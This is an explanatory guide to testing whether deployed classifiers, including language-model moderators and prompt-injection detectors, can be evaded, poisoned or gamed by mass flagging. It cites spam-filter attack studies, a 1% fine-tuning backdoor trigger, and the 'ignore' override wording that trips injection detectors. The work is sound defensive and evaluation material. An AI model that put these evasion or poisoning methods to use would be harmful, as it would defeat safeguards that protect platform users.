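# How to Measure Whether a Deployed Classifier Can Be Manipulated

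## What it means for a classifier to be open to manipulation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, social networks use them to find posts that break their rules, and chatbot companies use them to screen requests. A classifier is deployed once it makes decisions about real inputs. Some of the people affected by those decisions will change what they write or report to get the decision they want. The classifier is open to manipulation to the extent that these changes succeed.

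A deployed classifier includes the trained model, the cut-off that turns the model's output into a decision, any filters that run before or after the model, the human reviewers who check the results, and the feedback the operator uses to retrain it. An outsider without access to the model may still be able to influence one of the other parts.

### From input to decision

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The spam filters of the early 2000s are the easiest to follow, because their scores are plain sums. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe such a filter as a list of weights, one for each feature of a message, plus a threshold T. A feature might be the presence of a particular word: xᵢ is 1 if the word is there and 0 if it isn't. The score is

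w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the filter flags the message if the score is above T. Words typical of spam have positive weights, and words typical of ordinary mail have negative ones. Lowd and Meek call the distance between the score and T the gap. It is the amount of weight that somebody would have to add or remove to reverse the decision. A message that scores 3.2 against a threshold of 2.0 has a gap of 1.2, so three extra words with a weight of −0.5 each would carry it through.

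Neural networks and language models compute their scores in ways that are much harder to follow, but the result is often still a number compared with a cut-off. A classifier can also have more than one cut-off. SpamBayes, an open-source filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied in 2008, sorts mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure". A platform does something similar when it sends items with middling scores to a human reviewer.

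The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of violating inputs that it misses. Lowering the threshold T reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so a spam filter catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set their thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set. They concede that this rate looks high and attribute it partly to inconsistent labelling by the volunteers who sorted the messages.

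Outsiders can influence this system in three ways. They write the inputs. They can also report or rate what other people write, and the operator may act directly on those reports and ratings. Finally, their messages and reports may end up in the data the operator uses to train the next version.

### Three weaknesses

A disproportionate response occurs when a feature of the input affects the decision far more than it should. The standard example is a harmless sentence that mentions a minority group and gets flagged as abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, describes this as a common fault of toxicity classifiers, which associate the names of groups with toxicity. This fault can do harm without an attacker. But a classifier can also overreact to a word that lowers the score, and an attacker could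 add that word to abusive text to avoid detection.

Evasion means rewriting a violating input so that it keeps its meaning but the classifier does not flag it. A spammer advertising a cheap product, for example, can replace the words "free" and "sale" with synonyms. The definition requires the meaning to survive because anyone can get a message past a filter by deleting its content. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this requirement as a penalty for each change to the message, and the attacker stops when the total penalty exceeds the value of getting the message delivered.

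The remaining weakness is that coordinated activity by many accounts can shift the classifier's decisions. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of spam messages in Gmail as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn from the reports. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how far, if at all, they changed the filter's decisions.

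### What a fixed model can still suffer

If the operator never retrains the model, it can still respond disproportionately and attackers can still evade it, because both faults lie in its existing weights. But no number of people acting together can change those weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), which assigns evasion to the deployment stage and data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data, to the training stage.

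When a classifier is retrained, a coordinated group can manipulate it with a small participating share (the fraction of users or data points that the group controls). Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that retrains the spam filter SpamBayes periodically, say weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. Their simulated attacker sent messages full of ordinary vocabulary. The organisation correctly labelled these as spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the messages were enormous. At a 2% share, they held more than six times as many words and other tokens as all the genuine mail combined.

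Groups can manipulate outcomes even when the model is fixed. Many platforms let users flag content, and if enough flags hide a post or suspend an account, a group can trigger that penalty without changing the post's score. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, collect cases from earlier research and reporting in which activists used flagging to close the Instagram accounts of porn performers and political groups used it to remove their rivals' content from Facebook. Bursztein advises avoiding any direct loop from feedback to penalty and first checking whether the feedback is authentic.

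Kath and colleagues describe language-model moderators that look up examples or slang in an external store and give them to the model along with the post, so a new term takes effect without retraining. If user reports feed such a store, coordinated activity can shift the decisions of a model with frozen weights much as it shifts those of a retrained one. It is therefore better to ask an operator which parts of the system change in response to what users do than to ask only whether the model is ever retrained.

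### An invented moderation system

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 1% break its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of the violating posts and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

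The classifier catches 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 harmless posts, which is 9,900. So only 9,000 of the 18,900 flags a day are right, or about 48%. This happens without any fault or attack. Harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so flagging 1% of them produces more flags than catching 90% of the violating posts.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 98.91%, slightly lower than the 99% a classifier would score if it flagged nothing.

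The 1,000 missed posts also give later measurements a baseline, since one violating post in ten gets through without any effort by its author. If a tester rewrites a representative sample of violating posts and 10% of the rewritten versions pass, the rewriting has not raised the overall pass rate.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Operators normally evaluate a classifier on a test set, a labelled sample of past inputs that they held back from training. This gives a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on similar inputs. An attacker, however, picks the next input after observing some of the classifier's behaviour. Dalvi and colleagues write C(x) for the classifier's decision on an input x, and A(x) for whatever the adversary turns x into. An ordinary test set measures how often C(x) is right, but an operator facing an adversary needs to know how often C(A(x)) is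 right.

Dalvi and colleagues trained a standard spam filter on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. On unmodified mail, in the setting with the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate messages, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 of the legitimate ones. When a simulated adversary could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. When the adversary could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408. False positives stayed at 2 because the adversary had no reason to change legitimate mail, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked messages would not have noticed either attack. Nobody could have predicted these failures from the original test result alone, though they are closer to a worst case than to a forecast because the adversary knew the filter completely.

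The same pattern appears outside spam. *Man vs. Machine* studied workers paid to run malicious campaigns on the Chinese site Weibo. It found that standard detectors identified these workers with 95% to 99% accuracy but could be highly vulnerable once the workers changed their behaviour.

Manipulation can be hard to recognise even with fresh test data. In the invented system, suppose one group writes 500 of the 10,000 daily violating posts and discovers a rewrite that always passes. The old test set still shows a catch rate of 90%. A new, correctly labelled sample of live posts would show 85.5%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary drift. But the catch rate for that group is zero, and other groups can copy the rewrite.

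Disproportionate responses are hard to detect in the average for a different reason, which is that they affect few inputs. Say 5,000 harmless posts a day mention a particular religious minority and the classifier flags 1,000 of them. The false-positive rate for those posts is 20%, but the overall rate can remain exactly 1% if the rate for all other posts is about 0.9%. A test set of a few thousand random posts would contain perhaps one or two dozen that mention the minority.

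An ordinary test set does not capture coordinated activity. The operator scores a frozen model on a fixed list of inputs that contains no reports or ratings, and does so before the next round of retraining.

### From spam filters to language-model moderators

Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between two players, whereas others in their field usually assumed that the process generating the data does not respond to the classifier. Their adversary-aware filter inferred which messages an attacker would have disguised. Against added words, it missed only 93 of the 481 spam messages and had no false positives, though it was given the attacker's options and costs. When the two sides played this word-adding game repeatedly, they never reached an equilibrium. Words that spammers added to look innocent became suspicious, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then became innocent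 again.

A year later Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker learns by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones the filter blocks. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. When the attacker could draw on a full English dictionary, the median successful disguise took 10 word changes against one kind and 23 against the other. More than half the time, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. The attacker had to send a median of 119,000 messages against the first kind and 261,000 against the second, although Lowd and Meek note that they had not designed the method to keep that number low. How much the attacker knows and how many tries they get have been central questions ever since.

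Attacks on training data entered the research literature at about the same time. NIST dates the first, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006, and the spam-filter work of Nelson and colleagues followed in 2008. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to compute evasive inputs for neural networks. This led to a large literature on images, much of it about changes too small for a person to see. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In one study that NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 evasive samples, whose creators had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

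Today's moderation systems tend to be layered. According to Kath and colleagues, large language models are too slow and expensive to check every post on a large platform, so smaller models handle most posts and pass on the ambiguous ones, such as sarcasm or coded insults. Some specialised models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, take the platform's written policy as input, so an administrator can change the rules without retraining the model. Language models also help to label training data, summarise evidence for human reviewers and audit past decisions.

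Language models used as classifiers still have the old weaknesses. The survey cites work in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one wording of the instructions and neutral under another. It also cites an attack that planted a hidden trigger phrase by altering 1% of the data for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. A measurement may also become outdated quickly. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, a news summary of the survey, mentions toxicity scores from a single commercial interface that varied significantly from one evaluation period to the next.

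## Choosing which attacker to test against

A classifier's attack success rate depends on the attacker. How often Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter failed depended on what they let the adversary change. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rate also depends on which attempts the tester makes. A tester who makes one successful attempt and stops will report a 100% failure rate. If the same tester also makes 99 attempts that don't work, the rate drops to 1%, although the system is just as vulnerable. Testers therefore have to describe the attacker before they start, in enough detail that someone else could repeat the test.

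### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to get violating content through a moderation system, have harmless content removed, or change the decisions that everyone else receives. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), has standard names for most of these goals. In an *integrity violation*, the attacker makes the system produce the predictions they want. One example is getting a scam advert past the filter, which is done by evasion. Another is getting a rival's harmless post classified as abuse, but the attacker usually can't edit the rival's post and has to work through reports or training data instead. In an *availability breakdown*, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service, as in the attack that made SpamBayes useless for ordinary mail.

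The names don't fit moderation perfectly. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A group can get a post hidden by mass flagging without changing the model's score. That attack arguably falls outside their scope, but an operator should still test for it.

The tester also needs a rule about what has to stay the same for an attempt to count. Research on images often limits the size of the change, so that nobody has to judge whether the picture still shows the same thing. Wang and colleagues point out that real attackers normally have no such limit, and text has no obvious equivalent of a change too small to see. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a 2021 contest that had a more practical rule. Contestants could alter the code of a phishing page as they liked, as long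 as the page still looked the same in a browser. An evasion counted if a detector then gave the page a phishing probability below 0.1.

For posts, the equivalent requirement is that the rewritten version still breaks the same rule and tells readers the same thing. In a test of false removals, the target post must be harmless and the attacker must not change it. In a test of whether a group can change decisions for everyone, the tester should measure the change on posts the group didn't write.

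### What the attacker can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of attacker access when testing defences for language models. An attacker with full knowledge can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. An attacker who can see scores can submit any input and read its scores. An attacker who can see only decisions learns just the final output.

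Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and a post scores 0.92. The attacker tries a rewrite that scores 0.81, and the classifier flags that too. Only an attacker who can see scores would know that the rewrite came closer to passing. This is partly why Lowd and Meek's attacker, who saw only decisions, needed so many messages.

What a tester can conclude depends on the level of access and on whether the attack worked:

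- **Full knowledge.** A success proves that a passing rewrite exists, but not that an outsider would find it. A failure is the best evidence of robustness that a test can provide, if the tester searched hard. It still isn't proof, because another method might have worked.
- **Visible scores.** This is the right level for a service that returns a confidence value to its customers. An operator can also run the same attack with and without scores. The difference in success rate estimates how much protection hiding them would give.
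- **Visible decisions only.** A success means that outsiders with the same budget can probably do it today. A failure says little about an attacker with ten times as many attempts, or one who has obtained a copy of the model.

Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge "white-box", minimal or no knowledge "black-box", and everything in between "gray-box". Their black-box attacker may receive either labels or the model's confidence, so the term doesn't specify whether the attacker sees scores. Papers also use these terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one that called an attacker without the training data "white-box" and another that called nearly the same attacker "gray-box". They recommend dropping these terms and specifying perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, along with the exact form of the output. For a moderation system, an attacker might have perfect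 knowledge of the published rules, zero knowledge of the model, and feedback only on whether the post stays up.

Even that may overstate what an attacker can observe. Apruzzese and colleagues report that a spammer blocked on Facebook typically can't tell which layer of the system blocked them. The response might be a ban, a removal, a CAPTCHA or nothing for the time being, and the same input can produce different responses at different times.

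### What an attempt costs

The query budget is the number of attempts the attacker may make. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic budget for a hosted model must be limited, because the operator can ban users and patch the weakness. The budget therefore depends on how many accounts the attacker has. If a platform suspends an account after five removals, an attacker with 100 accounts can fail 500 times before losing them all, whatever number the test plan allows.

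Query counts are easy to record, and researchers often use them to measure how hard an attack is to carry out, but they can be misleading. In the phishing contest, contestants had to get ten pages past seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by successful evasions and by queries. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. By query count, the winning attack was the easiest. But the winning team was two people with extensive expertise, who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated its attack and spent little human effort on it.

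Calendar time is a rough measure too. The winners waited to see how the others did, so they worked for fewer than 42 days. A test plan should record attempts, working hours, money and expertise separately, because an attacker can often trade one for another.

### The strongest attacker or the likeliest one

Nasr and colleagues argue that these budgets should be generous enough to test a defence against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows its design and whose computing power the tester has not artificially restricted. They say weak tests make defences look more secure than they are. They broke 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They also reject the objection that their attacks take too much computation. If a cluster of graphics processors can overcome a defence in 24 hours, they don't regard it as secure in the way cryptography is,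 where breaking a system would take more computation than anyone can supply.

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at companies including Meta and Norton, argue that this is the wrong attacker for most operators to worry about. In their study of evasive phishing pages, mentioned earlier, the most common trick was to alter the style of the company's name, which doesn't require a gradient. It appeared on 25 of the 100 pages. They also searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

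This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because the phishing pages came from a set that the detector had marked as uncertain. If an attack was good enough to make the detector confidently label a page "harmless", that page would not be in the set. The researchers also say they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages without asking them.

One study proposes assessing attacks by their economics. The operator compares the attacker's likely benefit with the attacker's cost to estimate roughly how likely an attack is. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, which the operator uses to decide whether a countermeasure is worth its cost. In the study's sample of 88 papers from leading security conferences, 27% didn't mention economics.

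Later work has mostly extended this argument. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the case for systems that detect network intrusions, which outsiders can't normally query, let alone inspect. (The paper proposes a very cheap defence, so this conclusion suits it.)

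An attacker without gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real adversary could follow much the same strategy as a gradient attack but pick the changes at random and keep the best ones. This would presumably take more attempts, but it would require no inside knowledge, only some measure of which changes were better.

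Much of the disagreement arises because the papers ask different questions. Nasr and colleagues say they are studying whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, but say that companies with limited money will reasonably start with the common threats. The remaining dispute is over how far an operator can rely on an attack being expensive. There are two reasons for caution. First, an attacker pays to discover a rewrite only once. If the discovery costs $5,000 and the rewrite then works on 50,000 posts, it costs ten cents a post. Second, attacks become cheaper over time. Wang and colleagues recommend language models as automated red teamers partly because a university can afford them, which means a spam business can too.

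An operator should test against the strongest attacker when choosing between two models, when deciding whether to describe a classifier as robust, or when a single miss could be catastrophic. Wang and colleagues generally favour realistic attackers, but acknowledge that tests with full access to the model can help developers who want extra robustness, even if outsiders will only be able to query it. A test that measures the resources an attack requires is more useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire, which countermeasure to build first, or whether the current level of abuse is tolerable. The operator needs some evidence of who the attackers are. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends profiling them using threat intelligence and the system's own logs, and updating the profiles often.

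### Shadow copy or live service

A shadow copy is a separate copy of the deployed classifier that testers can attack without affecting real users. They can freeze it, make thousands of attempts and know exactly which version they attacked. But a copy of the model alone leaves out most of the defences. In Facebook's system, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, content classification is the last of four layers. The others check for automated activity, accounts with illegitimate access, and behaviour unlike that of normal users. An attacker who needs 5,000 quick attempts to beat the content model alone might never get past the automation layer.

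Testing a copy of the model on its own tends to overstate the danger, but it can also miss attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the step that prepares an image for the model. That step turned the image into a different picture, which the model then labelled correctly. A tester who fed images straight to the model would have found nothing wrong.

A test on the live service covers every layer of the system, but each successful attempt may put a violating post in front of real people. Failed attempts take up reviewers' time, and test posts can end up in the training data. The results are harder to interpret if the operator updates the system during the test. Outside testers need the operator's permission, and Apruzzese and colleagues suggest bug-bounty programmes with clear rules as one way to give it. A test of false removals should target only posts from the testers' own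 accounts.

It usually makes sense to search for attacks on a shadow copy that includes as many of the other layers as possible, then confirm a few on the live service with posts that only test accounts can see. Even this confirmation isn't fully realistic, because ordinary users can't read or report the posts. Wang and colleagues advise testing each safeguard both by itself and in a realistic setting, since two safeguards that miss the same things may be no better than one. They also want testers to report how the test still differs from real use.

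### A specification for the invented platform

The hypothetical platform's classifier catches 90% of violating posts. The operator wants to know how many it would still catch if one group began rewriting its flagged posts. All the figures below are invented.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get violating posts through |
| Attacker | Two people with no training in machine learning |
| System | Shadow copy with the live threshold, filters and account rules; no retraining during the test |
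| Knowledge | The published rules; nothing about the model |
| Feedback | Whether the post stays up |
| Sample | 400 violating posts, drawn at random from those the classifier now flags |
| Query budget | Up to five rewrites per post |
| Accounts | One per post; the platform suspends it after five removals |
| Money and time | $1 for the account and ten minutes' work at $15 an hour, or $3.50 per post and $1,400 in all |
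| What must stay unchanged | Two of three raters, who don't know the classifier's decision, agree that the rewrite breaks the same rule and conveys the same message |
| Attack success rate | Posts with at least one rewrite that passes both the classifier and the raters, divided by 400 |
| Pass mark | No more than 33 successes |

The sample contains only posts that the classifier flags, because one in ten violating posts already gets through without rewriting. The threshold stays at its live setting because a lower one would make evasion look harder than it is.

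The pass mark depends on the lowest catch rate the operator will accept against authors who use these methods. Suppose that rate is 80%. If a share *s* of the flagged posts gets through after rewriting, the catch rate falls to 0.9 × (1 − *s*), which equals 0.8 when *s* is one ninth (11.1%), or about 44 of the 400 posts. A pass mark of 33 leaves a reasonable margin for sampling luck, because if the true share getting through were exactly 11.1%, a test would produce 33 or fewer successes only about 4% of the time. This calculation treats the posts as independent, and they are less so if the testers find a trick on one post and reuse it on the next.

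The operator should write down the pass threshold before the first attempt. An operator who had already seen a result of 37 successes in 400 attempts, or 9.25%, would be tempted to call it a pass because it is below 11.1%.

At the pass mark, each success would cost the group about $42. Whether that deters them depends on how much a post earns and whether they can reuse the rewrite. If the operator is choosing between this model and a replacement, it can rerun the test on both with visible scores and 1,000 attempts per post. That comparison needs the same posts and raters for both models, with each model's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless posts, but it doesn't need a price limit or a pass mark.

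## Testing for disproportionate responses to particular inputs

A test for overreaction checks whether some feature gets harmless posts flagged, whereas the test specified above starts from violating posts. A paired test does this by comparing the classifier's decisions on two inputs that differ only in that feature. Counting the flags on harmless posts that have the feature isn't enough, because those posts usually differ from others in many ways.

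The tester lists suspect features and writes pairs of inputs that differ in one of those features. People confirm that the correct label is the same for both versions. The tester then runs the classifier on both and compares the scores.

### Choosing features and writing pairs

| Feature | Version without it | Version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity term | My neighbour brought us soup. | My Muslim neighbour brought us soup. |
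| Dialect | She usually works late. | She be working late. |
| Language | The match starts at eight. | El partido empieza a las ocho. |
| Topic word | How do I stop this program? | How do I kill this program? |
| Formatting | Please read the rules. | PLEASE READ THE RULES. |

People affected by a classifier often know which features to suspect. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the researchers wrote tests for this error.

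Word counts can also identify candidates for testing. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) studied detectors of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into a language model's input to override its operator's. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then looked for large differences in rank. A word that ranks 40th in the attacks and 900th in the ordinary requests is a good candidate. They also ran a detector on each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags is worth testing. They did this to repair their own detector, but an operator with a shadow copy could use the same scan to build a list of tokens to test.

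The pairs can come from templates such as "I live with two [group]" or from real posts with one feature changed. Templates take little effort to write and are easy to control. Real posts are closer to what the classifier will receive, but substitutions in them are more likely to produce nonsense or change the meaning.

Annotators then have to label both versions without seeing the classifier's decisions. For HateCheck, five trained annotators labelled each case, and the researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with everything else from the same template. Human labelling matters even more when a language model writes the variants. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase harmful comments and then checked a sample by hand. In one set, 19 of 200 paraphrases were harmless, and in another, 16 of 100 were.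 For dialect pairs, the annotators should know the dialect. Annotators are less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when told which dialect it is in.

It also helps to include control pairs. If the test adds "Muslim" to sentences, the controls can add "elderly", which also makes each sentence one word longer. If both additions change the same number of decisions, the classifier is probably just unstable. A language model used as a classifier may even give different answers to the same input, so the tester should submit some inputs twice to see how often that happens.

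### Scoring the pairs

Let xᵢ be the version of pair i without the feature and xᵢ′ the version with it. The score is s, and C is the decision, which is 1 if the classifier flags the input and 0 if it doesn't. For n pairs:

flip rate = (1/n) Σ |C(xᵢ′) − C(xᵢ)|

mean score gap = (1/n) Σ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)]

ratio of false-positive rates = FPR_A / FPR_B

FPR_A and FPR_B are the false-positive rates for groups A and B. In a paired test, the two groups are the versions with and without the feature.

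The flip rate counts changes in either direction. The mean score gap has a sign, so rises and falls can cancel out. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by averaging the absolute differences, but the result doesn't show which version scored higher. No average shows how the changes are spread across posts. A mean gap of 0.04 could mean that every post rose by 0.04, which would hardly matter, or that 5% of posts rose by 0.8 while the rest stayed the same.

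Suppose the operator of the invented platform takes 1,000 harmless posts about religion and adds the name of a religious minority to each. Reviewers confirm that all 2,000 versions are harmless. The classifier gives these decisions:

| | Flagged with the term | Not flagged with the term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the term | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Not flagged without the term | 60 | 920 | 980 |
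| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Adding the term causes 60 new flags and removes 15, so the flip rate is 75/1,000, or 7.5%. The false-positive rate rises from 2.0% to 6.5%, which is a net gap of 4.5 percentage points and a ratio of 3.25.

Some of that could be luck. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only the pairs on which the decision changed. If b pairs gained a flag and c pairs lost one, the statistic is

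(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 15)² / (60 + 15) = 2,025 / 75 = 27

The test starts by assuming that the term is as likely to remove a flag as to add one. The 75 changed pairs would split like 75 tosses of a fair coin, with about 37 or 38 on each side. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from even. By chance, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 27 about once in five million times. An operator who tests 50 terms should expect two or three to pass 3.84 by chance, so a long list needs a stricter cut-off.

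A large statistic doesn't mean a large effect. If the same 60 and 15 had come from 100,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 27, but the net gap would be only 0.045 points. If the term had added 40 flags and removed 40 in the original sample, the statistic would be zero even though it had changed 8% of the decisions. The operator should report the flip rate, along with the net gap and its margin of error, which here puts the gap between about 2.8 and 6.2 points.

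The calculation also treats the pairs as independent. A thousand pairs made from 20 templates are closer to 20 observations than to 1,000, because a classifier that errs on a template with one word inserted will probably err with most other words too. When pairs share templates, the tester should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole templates.

### Identity terms and HateCheck

The modern identity-term tests began at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that had built a toxicity classifier for online comments. In 2018 Dixon, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and tested them on about 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, that contained common identity terms. The classifiers had a high false-positive rate on sentences containing words such as "gay", because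 those words appeared unusually often in abusive comments in the training data. To correct this, the researchers added harmless text that used the terms. According to slides published by Data Council, they added 4,620 examples to an original 127,820.

Garg and colleagues compared toxicity scores for sentences that differed only in an identity term. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. When they swapped identity terms in harmless internet forum comments of at most ten tokens, the average absolute difference in score was 0.140.

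Garg and colleagues then tried several methods to remove the gap, one of which replaced every listed identity term with the same placeholder. This brought the gap on those terms to exactly zero, but on unlisted terms it was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the untreated model. A tester should therefore keep some terms secret from the people fixing the classifier. The placeholder model also gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, so it would flag both at the 0.5 threshold they used. It would still get a perfect result on a test that only swaps one group for another, so the tester also needs versions that mention no group.

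HateCheck covers far more than identity terms. It has 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, 18 of them hateful and 11 harmless. Each harmless case is a small alteration of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". This reverses the logic of a paired test, because here the correct label changes and the decision should change with it. A classifier that relies on keywords will fail to notice. Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial services, Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, in December 2020 and January 2021:

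| Type of case | Correct label | Perspective correct | SiftNinja correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hatred of a group, stated outright | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Neutral statement naming a group | Harmless | 84.1% | 100% |
| Positive statement naming a group | Harmless | 54.0% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |

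Perspective caught nearly all the explicit hatred but also flagged most of the statements objecting to it. SiftNinja flagged few harmless cases, but it caught only 9% of the hateful ones, so a test for false positives should also measure the detection rate.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck's cases average about nine words, and all are in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, which targeted groups use among themselves, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. An operator therefore can't just translate a list of suspect features to test a classifier in another language.

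### Audits of commercial moderation services

Many platforms rent a classifier from another company and see only its scores. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services, from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI, with about five million queries in 2024. For part of the audit, they made sentence pairs by replacing terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant group. They made 25,738 pairs from artificial sentences and 9,190 from real posts.

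On average, most of the marginalised groups' terms raised the hate score, though often only slightly. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, appearing in every service and both sets of sentences. The mean gap was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label. Terms for Latin American people usually produced lower scores than "white" did. Amazon's service reacted strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews in harmless sentences, but not in hateful ones, where the score was already high and the term had less room to raise it. An operator who tested only abusive posts would have missed this overreaction.

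In the same audit, Hartmann and colleagues also compared error rates on existing collections of labelled posts, and the results did not always agree with those of the paired test. One collection had 400 sentences about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385. The service's error rates led the researchers to expect a large gap for Muslim identity terms in the paired test too, but they didn't find one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives, and say the discrepancy needs more research.

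Achara and Chhabra tested OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai on comments labelled by the group they mention. They mainly measured demographic parity, which compares how often the classifier flags comments mentioning each group. OpenAI did worst, particularly on sexual orientation, and Google did best. In contrast, OpenAI seemed the least biased in Hartmann and colleagues' paired test, published the same year.

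The choice of measure probably explains much of this. Demographic parity doesn't account for whether a comment deserved its flag, so an accurate classifier will appear to mistreat a group that attracts more real abuse, while one that flags almost everything will appear fair. Google's classifier had false-positive rates of 39% to 77% across the four collections in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, and it came close to a random-label baseline in Achara and Chhabra's results. The audits used different comments, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but an operator choosing a service on fairness grounds would do better to rely on the paired result.

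These figures describe the services as they were when the researchers queried them. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments after a few months and got consistent results. But a provider can change its model at any time, so customers should keep their pairs and rerun them.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Prompt injection detectors have much the same fault, but different words trigger it. Attackers often tell a model to "ignore" its earlier instructions, so a detector trained on such attacks may flag a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They used the word counts described earlier to find candidate trigger words, and a language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list. A language model then wrote 339 harmless requests, 113 each with one, two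 and three trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

The figures below are shares of inputs that each detector flagged. The ordinary harmless requests and the attacks come from other test sets.

| Detector | Harmless, with trigger words | Harmless, ordinary | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
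| LlamaGuard3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu) | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

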